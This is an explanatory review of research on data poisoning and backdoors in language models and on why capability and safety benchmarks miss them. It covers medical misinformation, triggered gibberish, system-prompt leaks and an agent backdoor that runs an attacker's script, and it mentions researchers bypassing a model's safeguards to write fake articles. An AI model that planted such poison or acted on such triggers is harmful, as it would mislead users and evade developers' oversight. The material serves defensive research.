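# Why standard benchmarks fail to reveal poisoned language models

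## What is a poisoned language model, and what do benchmarks test?

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns these probabilities from an enormous body of writing, much of it copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. A language model is poisoned if somebody planted text in its training data to give it a behaviour its developer does not want. The planted text is the poison, and its share of all the training tokens is the poisoning rate. Developers usually examine a new model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, but a poisoned model can get scores similar to a clean model's.

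Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model practises next-token prediction on billions or trillions of tokens and picks up language, facts and most of its general ability. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, reward the answers that people or automatic checks prefer, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Post-training data is usually private and curated, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whereas pretraining data comes largely from strangers. Pretraining data is therefore easier to poison, but the effect has to survive the rest of training.

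Pretraining a model is expensive, so many experiments start from a finished model and plant the poison by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller data set. These experiments show what a poisoned model can look like, but they are weaker evidence of how well the same poison would work if it were planted during pretraining. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure. Someone who can only post text on the web is limited to data poisoning.

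### Poison with a trigger and poison without one

A trigger is a string or condition in the prompt that switches on a planted behaviour. For example, an attacker could publish pages on which gibberish always follows the meaningless string *zorvex-41*. A model that learned the association would write ordinary prose until a prompt contained *zorvex-41*, and then produce random fragments of words. This is triggered poison, also called a backdoor. Triggers can also look ordinary: Hu and colleagues made one out of common file paths that contain the word "anthropic", and Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the syntax of a sentence is the trigger.

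Topic poison has no trigger. It changes the model's answers about one narrow subject, whoever asks. Suppose Veltramine, an imaginary blood-pressure tablet, harms unborn children, but the attacker's pages describe it as safe in pregnancy. A model that absorbs this claim will repeat it to pregnant women, pharmacists and journalists alike. Fendley and colleagues fit such cases into their scheme with an "identity trigger", a trigger function that leaves the prompt unchanged.

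In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained language models on Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the false posts, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson.

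A tester can find the *zorvex-41* backdoor only by trying that string. An ordinary question about Veltramine and pregnancy would reveal the Veltramine poison, but the tester would have to think to ask about that medicine out of thousands.

### How planted text gets into web-scale data

Developers typically build pretraining data from a web crawl, such as the public archive Common Crawl. They extract the plain text from each page and filter out most of it. Earlier demonstrations of poisoning used well-known sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining data set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a much broader source, the comment sections of ordinary web pages, where an attacker can post with automated software.

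Posting a comment achieves nothing if the crawler misses it or a filter deletes the page. The study's method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance of getting all the way through as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(crawler's text extraction keeps it) × P(page passes the filters)

Graf and colleagues estimated the first factor by scanning 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took stored copies of such pages, replaced real comments with their own question-and-answer pairs (37.5 words on average), and ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filtering rules about length, repetition and the like kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% overall. Multiplying 0.034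 by 0.719 by 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13%, which is roughly double Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

An attacker who wants *n* poisoned pages in the final data must try about *n*/0.0013 pages. For 250 pages that is about 190,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. This estimate assumes pages drawn at random, most of which have no comment section. An attacker who skipped those would have to place only about 6,300 comments, if the crawler came back to the same pages. But the 3.4% includes all pages that show comments, whether or not a stranger can post on them. In the study's tally of comment platforms, 84,429 of 372,883 pages, fewer than a quarter, took comments without an account. The team tested posting only on its own local copies of WordPress, because posting on live sites might do harm. Spam protection on real servers could therefore lower the odds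 further. The estimate also relies on the filters of one open data set, and commercial developers may use others.

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements, because the stored page holds an empty placeholder that a browser fills in later. Advertising is therefore not a workable way to get poisoned text into the crawl.

Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased poisoned pages this way, gibberish tied to a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing would probably remove the poison from most of the *zorvex-41* pages but leave most of the Veltramine claims intact.

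### How many documents it takes

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption.

The experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all pretrained from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount in separate runs. Each data set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Every combination was repeated three times, for a total of 72 models.

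The planted behaviour was the same as in the *zorvex-41* example. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To measure success, the team had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as tokens become harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

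One hundred poisoned documents failed to install the backdoor at any model size. With 250 or 500, models of every size ended training with a perplexity increase of more than 200 after the trigger. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens), compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. The larger model saw over twenty times more clean text and still learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution. In an experiment that needed less compute, they resumed the pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share of the data.

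None of this establishes that 250 is a universal number. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker can plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives post-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The documents were also long, at about 1,680 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words is roughly 50 tokens. So 250 comments that survive filtering contain much less poisoned text than 250 of these documents, and neither study tested that combination. In its account of the experiment, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle was always getting any particular page into the training data, rather than the number of pages needed.

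More complicated behaviours seem to need more poison. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that issues commands on a computer, download and run an attacker's script. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens and then gave them full post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts containing a rare-string trigger, even with 32 tries per prompt. This result comes from a single training run. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, two hundred times as much poison, the same trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts on average, and a file-path trigger worked on 92.7%. *SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found a similar pattern for hidden tool calls by agents. The number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share, but nothing took hold with fewer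 than 750.

All of these counts concern triggered poison. The nearest pretraining evidence on topic poison again comes from Graf and colleagues, who planted claims favouring one company over a rival (Boeing over Airbus, for example) and checked which of two otherwise identical sentences the model rated more probable. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's side 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a model without the poison. Post-training on clean conversations shrank the gap from 11.2 points to 2.3, and it is hard to draw much from a gap that small with only 20 held-out pairs per rivalry. Post-training erased more of the effect in larger models, but the backdoor studied by Hu and colleagues grew stronger with model size, so there is no general rule yet about whether scale protects a model.

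### What a benchmark measures

A capability benchmark tests what a model can do. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from anatomy to abstract algebra. A program gives the model each question, takes the option the model assigns the highest probability, and compares it with the answer key. If a test calls for written output, the program may check for an exact match with a reference answer, as Hu and colleagues did for computer commands.

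A safety benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusals can take any wording, so a judge has to read the responses. The judge is often another language model. For example, in the fine-tuning part of their study, Souly and colleagues used harmful questions from a collection called StrongReject and had GPT-4o label each response as compliance or refusal. The score is usually the percentage of requests refused.

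In both cases the reported number is an average. If item *i* earns a mark *s*ᵢ, say 1 for a correct answer or a refusal and 0 otherwise, then a benchmark of *N* items reports

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

The benchmark's designers chose its items in advance, without *zorvex-41* or Veltramine in mind. Construct validity is the extent to which such an average measures the quality it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. A refusal rate of 99% describes only how the model responded to the requests on the list. Concluding that the model is safe requires assuming that those requests represent everything users will type, and an attacker who plants a backdoor is trying to make that assumption false.

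### Clean twins, audits and access

The best way to tell what a poison did to a model is to compare it with a clean twin, a model trained in the same way but without the poison. Tian and Rizoiu trained both models from the same base, on the same number of rows in the same order. The only difference was that certain statements named a false capital city in the poisoned model's data and the true one in the twin's. They also trained a second clean model with a different random seed, to measure how much two clean models differ by chance. A twin matters because extra training can damage a model on its own, and without one an experimenter could easily blame the poison for that damage. In some of Tian and Rizoiu's runs, models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but still failed most of the decisions they had to write out.

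A developer who suspects that a finished model is poisoned seldom has a clean version to compare it with, because making one would require knowing which documents to leave out and paying to train the model again. The developer can instead audit the model, which means searching for unwanted behaviour without relying on a fixed benchmark. An auditor may vary the questions, follow up on a strange answer, or examine the model's internals.

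How much of this an auditor can do depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the responses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) asked fine-tuned models directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the opening words of an answer for the model to complete, and had the model write both sides of a conversation. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are its learned parameters, and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The auditor's prior knowledge is a separate factor. Lamerton and Roger graded their auditors in five levels, from one who knows only that models can have hidden objectives to one who knows what triggers the behaviour and whom it serves. For example, an auditor told to check Veltramine needs only one question and no access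 to the weights.

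## Do benchmarks notice false medical facts planted in the training data?

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment closely resembling the Veltramine example. The researchers planted false medical claims in a pretraining data set and trained language models on it from scratch. They used topic poison, with no trigger. The poisoned models produced harmful medical text more often than clean ones but scored about the same on the benchmarks routinely used for medical language models.

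### How the team planted the misinformation

The experiment used the Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models. It includes medical papers, court opinions, patents, e-mails and web pages. Alber and colleagues asked which of these sources a stranger could contaminate if the collection were compiled again today. They classed Common Crawl, GitHub, StackExchange and YouTube subtitles, among others, as vulnerable because anyone can upload text to them. They classed the papers and abstracts from PubMed as stable because the US National Library of Medicine regulates them. Wikipedia also counted as stable because volunteers moderate it, although they could miss vandalism of a little-read article. Most of the Pile's mentions of medical concepts come from PubMed, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl.

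The team picked 20 medical concepts from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 concepts, spread across about 4.5% of its documents. In each field, ten concepts were targets and the other ten were controls. The researchers bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and used it to write 5,000 fake medical articles for each target. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and the 50,000 needed for one field cost less than $100. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team is based, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

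The first models had 1.3 billion parameters and a design similar to GPT-3's. One was clean and six were poisoned, two for each field, with fake articles making up 0.5% of all the training text for one and 1% for the other. Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, in 30,000 batches of 1,048,576. TechSpot describes the poisoning rates as shares of the text about the targeted field, which would mean far less fake text.

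At the 1% rate, a model trained on about 314 million tokens of misinformation. The 50,000 articles for a field contain about 30 million tokens, so the model must have seen each article roughly ten times. The team fed the articles straight into the training batches. On the open web, the crawler and filters would exclude most of an attacker's articles, as Graf and colleagues showed for web comments. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an attacker could get the articles into the training data.

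A separate set of experiments on vaccines used much less poisoned data. For these, the team also trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on 104.7 billion tokens. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, about one million of those tokens were false. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the paper, which puts this at 2,000 articles that cost the researchers five dollars to generate.

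### How people judged the harm

These were base models, so the researchers gave them short openings to complete. Each opening combined a medical concept, whose name was chosen at random from its synonyms, with a word or two such as "treatment" or "risks". The model had to add at least 30 tokens. People then read hundreds of these passages from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each could cause medical harm.

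*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, describes the prompts as adversarial, but most resemble what people type into a search engine. Several of the vaccine openings mentioned dangers or side effects, which led the models towards the subject where the poison would do the most damage, but they did not request falsehoods.

At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, the models produced more misinformation about the targeted concepts. TechSpot reports that they also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the attack had not targeted. Poisoning that spreads to related subjects should be easier to notice in testing than poisoning confined to a single drug.

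With 0.001% of the training data poisoned, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, and the paper gives the increase in harmful content as 4.8%. That figure must mean percentage points, because a relative increase of 4.8% on so small a base would be a fraction of a point, too small to detect by reading hundreds of passages. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives the p-value as 0.03836. If the poison had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 4 of every 100 such experiments. The widely repeated claim that 0.001% is enough therefore rests on a result that only just met the usual cut-off of 5 in 100.

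### What the benchmarks measured

The team tested its models on two general benchmarks and on five sets of medical questions.

| Benchmark | Task | Items |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a narrative passage | 5,153 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a scene | 10,042 |
| MedQA (English) | Answer questions from medical licensing exams | 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | Answer yes, no or maybe, using a research abstract | 500 |
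| MedMCQA | Answer questions from medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions | 272 |
| MMLU professional medicine | Answer multiple-choice questions | 265 |

Language models tend to favour an option because of its position in the list. To offset this, Alber and colleagues also presented the choices in every possible order, averaged the probability the model gave each choice, and took the choice with the highest average as the model's answer. A difference between two models was therefore unlikely to come from one of them preferring a particular position.

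The poisoned models matched the clean ones on these benchmarks, including all five medical sets, which together contain 6,493 questions. The doctors' exams in those sets cover the same medical fields as the planted false facts. Yet human readers found more harm in the poisoned models' writing than in the clean models'.

PubMedQA was unlikely to detect this poisoning, though, because each question comes with an abstract that contains the evidence for the answer. A model can therefore answer correctly even if it has learned false facts about the disease. The exam-style sets rely on what the model has learned, so their failure to detect the poisoning is more informative.

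How informative the benchmark results are depends on how well the clean models did. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with no instruction tuning may do little better than guessing on a licensing exam. If the clean model is guessing, the poisoned one can guess just as well, so the benchmark cannot detect a loss of medical knowledge. Larger models that pass such exams have much more knowledge to lose, but Alber and colleagues did not poison any, and they used only one training data set.

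The researchers trained their own small models, but NYU Langone's summary wrongly says that they injected misinformation into the large models GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Their projection for LLaMA 2, quoted by TechSpot, is that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter version would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The projection keeps the poisoning rate at 0.001% and scales up the number of articles. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share when the attack makes a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. If the same is true of false medical claims, which is an open question, the attack would need far fewer than 40,000 articles.

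*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review published in 2026, cites this result to argue that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal. One harmful model that passes the benchmarks is enough to support this advice, and the study includes several. The study does not show that benchmarks would miss every medical poison, or the same poison in a stronger model.

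### Three remedies that did not measurably help

A developer might hope that ordinary precautions would suppress planted falsehoods even if no test revealed them. Alber and colleagues tried three.

The team tested three precautions on poisoned 4-billion-parameter models. The simplest was to begin every prompt with a sentence telling the model to keep to evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful answers. The second was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The team searched more than 23 million PubMed abstracts for the closest match to each prompt. They applied both of these precautions to the model with 0.001% poison in its training data. For the third, they fine-tuned a model with 0.1% poison on MedQuad, a set of 16,407 medical questions and answers, going through the whole set ten times.

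None of the three significantly reduced the rate of harmful completions. The researchers call these analyses rudimentary and note that their models had no instruction tuning, so they had never learned to follow a cautionary sentence or make good use of a retrieved abstract. An assistant that has learned both might respond differently.

The first two results also deserve caution because, at 0.001%, the poison raised the harm rate by an amount the team could barely distinguish from chance. A remedy that removed all of the added harm would lower the rate by only about that much, and a test could easily miss the difference. The retrieval search also found only nine different abstracts, so it was a narrow trial of the method. The statistical objection applies less to the fine-tuning result, because that model was trained on a hundred times as much poison.

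None of this tests full post-training. Graf and colleagues found that post-training on clean conversations removed most of the effect of planted claims about companies. Medical claims might fade in the same way, or they might persist because clean conversations rarely touch on them. The team that planted the medical claims proposed leaving the model as it is and screening its output against a medical knowledge graph, which caught 91.9% of harmful content.

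### Medical models altered by other routes

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied much stronger models. They used notes on real hospital patients and malicious instructions to generate advice that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or called for unnecessary scans. They then fine-tuned some models on this bad advice and others on sound advice for comparison.

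GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning, but for only 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. Its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. Yang and colleagues then tested the GPT-4o versions on three of the benchmarks that Alber and colleagues had used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the clean version first.

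| Subject of the fine-tuning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9 / 78.9 | 73.6 / 69.9 | 64.3 / 62.3 |
| Drug combinations | 80.8 / 80.2 | 73.1 / 71.7 | 67.7 / 61.2 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2 / 81.5 | 72.4 / 72.7 | 61.6 / 64.3 |

These models answer about 80% of MedQA questions correctly, so their scores had plenty of room to fall. A model that would talk most patients out of a vaccine still scored 78.9%. This partly answers the concern that the benchmarks failed to detect Alber and colleagues' poison only because the models were weak.

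Yang and colleagues describe the differences between the poisoned and clean models as negligible. That is fair for the diagnostic-test model, which scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks, but two of the other gaps are harder to dismiss. The anti-vaccination model scored 3.7 points below its clean counterpart on MedMCQA, where each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points and the three clean models were within 1.2 points of each other. The drug-combination model scored 6.5 points below its counterpart on PubMedQA, with standard errors of about 1.5 points, but the clean models also differed from one another by up to 6.1 points, so a gap of that size does not single out a poisoned model. A developer who could compare the anti-vaccination model with its clean counterpart might have noticed that something had changed, but one who couldn't would have seen only a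 respectable score of 69.9%. Neither could have told from the score that the problem involved vaccines.

Poisoning measurably changed the model's weights. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B, an open model, using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. They trained adapters on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples and found that the largest absolute weights grew with the share of poison. Slightly shrinking the adapter weights reduced the success rate of the attack that recommended needless X-rays from 100% to 72%, but it did less against some of the other attacks. The finding may help someone who can inspect an adapter and knows what a clean one looks like. It is hard to apply to pretraining, where there is no separate adapter to inspect and the poison may be one token in 100,000.

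In an earlier study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited a model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. They calculated a small change to a single layer that made the model give a false fact instead of the true one when prompted about a given subject. For example, an edit could make a model present insulin as a treatment for low blood sugar, when insulin lowers it further. Each attack changed about 1.1% of the weights.

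The team tested 1,025 false biomedical facts. After the edits, the models assigned more probability to the false completion and less to the true one, even when the prompt had different wording. Perplexity did not change, so a check based on it would have passed the edited models.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues wrote false statements linked to particular questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to edit Llama-3 8B. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36% of the questions. Planted false facts can therefore strongly affect a model's answers on a benchmark if the attacker happens to choose facts that the benchmark tests, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a strong reason to choose others.

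Neither study tests pretraining poisoning. In Yang and colleagues' study, the attacker controls the fine-tuning data, and the benchmarked models were fine-tuned only on poisoned examples. In Han and colleagues' study, the attacker edits the model's weights directly. These edits disturbed unrelated answers less than fine-tuning on false statements, which Han and colleagues used as a stand-in for data poisoning. Unchanged perplexity after an edit is therefore weak evidence that poisoned data would be equally hard to detect. The two studies do show that a model can perform well in general and still give dangerous medical advice, even when it is far more capable than Alber and colleagues' models.

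### Does the result hold outside medicine?

The medical experiments do not depend on the subject being medicine, and researchers have found similar results with other kinds of false or biased text. However, these researchers started with models that others had already pretrained, so their work does not replicate the experiments by Alber and colleagues.

The experiment by Tian and Rizoiu on false capital cities has the best controls. They gave MMLU to a poisoned model, built from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and to its clean twin. The poisoned model scored 4.39 points below the original model, but the clean twin had dropped almost as far. The gap between the twins was only 0.31 points, well within the range of chance. A second pair, trained on statements about the spleen, showed the same pattern, with the poisoned model scoring 8 points below the original and 0.2 below its twin. Continued training had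 made the models forget things, whether or not the training text was true.

Breaking the score down by subject did not do much to reveal the poison either. Accuracy in anatomy fell by 15.6 points after training on the false statements about the spleen, but it also fell by 10.4 points after training on the false statements about capital cities, which have nothing to do with anatomy.

*PoisonForge* (2026) covers more models but a later stage of training. It poisoned 1% of the instruction-tuning examples for 12 open models to bias their answers on chosen tasks. In the configuration most favorable to the attacker, the attack worked more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. The bias appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on other tasks, and standard benchmark scores fell by at most one percentage point. All the tasks involved open-ended writing in English, so the result may not extend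 to other languages or to multiple-choice answers.

Heavy poisoning can be more visible in benchmark scores. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text made up entirely of statements about 52 items of general knowledge. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and passed 55% when 90% or more were. Scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people want, stayed largely intact, but scores fell on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning on which Alber and colleagues' poisoned models had matched the clean ones. Alber and colleagues' models were trained on at least 99 tokens of ordinary text for every token of misinformation, whereas Churina and colleagues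 used no ordinary text in the extra training.

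## Do benchmarks notice behaviour tied to a secret trigger?

A benchmark with the right questions could have exposed the false medical claims that Alber and colleagues planted, but ordinary questions don't reveal behaviour tied to a secret trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to plant such behaviour during pretraining and test whether it lasted through post-training. Models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and the team found no significant change in capability scores. But a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not work after post-training. The study therefore doesn't show that a poisoned model can pass a safety benchmark and then comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears.

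### How the team planted and tested the triggers

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the code of OLMo, a family of fully open language models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models. They tried four attacks, with separate models for each. They placed the poison at random positions in the data, and it made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million.

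Post-training used only clean data and had two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of the examples taught helpfulness, and others taught safe responses to harmful questions. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

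Every poisoned document imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. A real attacker would not know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, so the team used the chat formats of five existing models and avoided the format it would use in post-training.

In the gibberish attack, the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. A publisher might want such a backdoor because putting the trigger on its web pages would stop a model from using them. After post-training, the team gave the models ordinary instructions and counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity, measured with another language model, was above 100. Poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts when the trigger was present, but no more than clean models did when it was absent.

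The team repeated this attack with less poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%, so the threshold for these models lay between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens, which is within that range, but they measured success before post-training and used a different kind of document.

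The second triggered attack taught models to repeat the user's prompt word for word. An attacker could use it to steal the private instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Clean models also leak their prompts if asked cleverly enough, so Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger with a handwritten request designed to extract prompts from clean models. The trigger extracted slightly less than the request did from the 604-million-parameter model and more from the larger ones. A tester who saw such a leak would have little reason to suspect poisoning, since clean models leak too.

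### The attack that had no trigger

The team also planted false or biased comparisons, an attack they call belief manipulation. They wrote 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual pairs in which the attacker's answer was always wrong, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. Each pair had 50 questions. The team used 40 as poison and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite answer.

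After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

This poison is tied to a topic, so it shows whenever somebody asks for the affected comparison. A geography benchmark with a question comparing Texas and California would score the false answer as wrong. Product preferences are harder to detect because "HP or Epson?" has no correct answer for a benchmark to score against. An auditor would have to notice that the model always recommends the same brand.

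This experiment used a lot of poisoned text, about 100 million tokens. The text contained 4,000 different questions, so at roughly 50 tokens per exchange, the models must have seen each one hundreds of times. Graf and colleagues planted similar claims at a hundredth of that rate, and post-training erased most of the effect. It is therefore uncertain whether an attacker with a realistic amount of text could plant a lasting preference.

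### Capability scores barely change

There is good evidence that capability benchmarks miss triggered poison in models of up to about 7 billion parameters, but most of it comes from studies later than that of Zhang and colleagues. They used eight benchmarks but published scores only for the clean models, and said only that the poisoned ones showed no significant difference. The clean models averaged only 47–51%, depending on size. On ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, two sets of four-option science questions, none scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so poisoning could hardly have lowered their scores. SciQ, another set of science questions, was a better test because the models scored 75–82%.

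The team planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Outside researchers could use them to measure the missing scores or run harder benchmarks.

Souly and colleagues did publish a direct comparison. Starting 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining, they trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model from their language-switching experiments on five batches of 1,024 poisoned examples each, then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the original model and the poisoned one.

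| Benchmark | Task | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 32.9 | 32.6 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 62.6 | 62.6 |
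| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation | 49.6 | 49.7 |

The largest gap is one point, on LogiQA. This is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the clean model's published score on that benchmark and its score when the team reran it. The comparison covers only one poisoned model, but several of these scores are far enough above chance that they could have fallen if the poison had done general damage. Immediately after the poisoned batches, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch language too. These accidental activations would have given a tester a better chance of finding the backdoor, but further clean training quickly reduced them.

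Hu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, planting a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's script. They used three model sizes, two triggers and two styles of poison, and trained each combination three times at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, versus 58.3% for a clean model. The gap was also less than one point at the other two sizes.

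They also tested the finished agents on 300 requests for computer commands. The 4-billion-parameter models poisoned with the more effective style got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. With only 300 prompts, the clean model's first-word score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so neither gap is good evidence of a real difference.

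The poisoned models never produced the malicious command on the same benchmark. On other ordinary tasks without the trigger, they issued it in at most 0.06% of responses. When the request included a file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter models issued it in 50.9% of single responses. An ordinary trigger like this carries some risk for the attacker, because a tester could include such a path by chance.

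Even a tester who knew the trigger could miss the backdoor by testing the model before fine-tuning. In one of the three training runs with the file-path trigger, the base model issued the malicious command on only 1.3% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was at least 83.8% in every run. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable.

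### Harmless triggers in models trained at full scale

Most of these experiments used far less data than modern models are trained on. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive to the end. The resulting models would also give researchers realistic test cases for detection methods.

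*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models that contain triggers of this kind. The team trained models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters on 2–4 trillion tokens, at least 20 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. For each trigger, the team included 25,600 poisoned samples in the training data and used each sample once.

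The team measured the effect by adding the triggers to 1,000 English documents from a web collection newer than the training data. The table shows how often each model switched to the intended language.

| Parameters | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Training on trillions of tokens of other text did not remove the triggers, and the larger models responded to them more reliably. However, 25,600 samples is about a hundred times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show how little poison would be enough at this scale.

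Gaperon also cannot show whether the triggers affected benchmark scores, because every model in the family contains them and there is no clean version for comparison. Godey and colleagues report that their models scored below most others of similar size. They link this to their training data, which favoured well-written text over the educational material that tends to raise benchmark scores. The low scores alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect that the models react to three Latin words.

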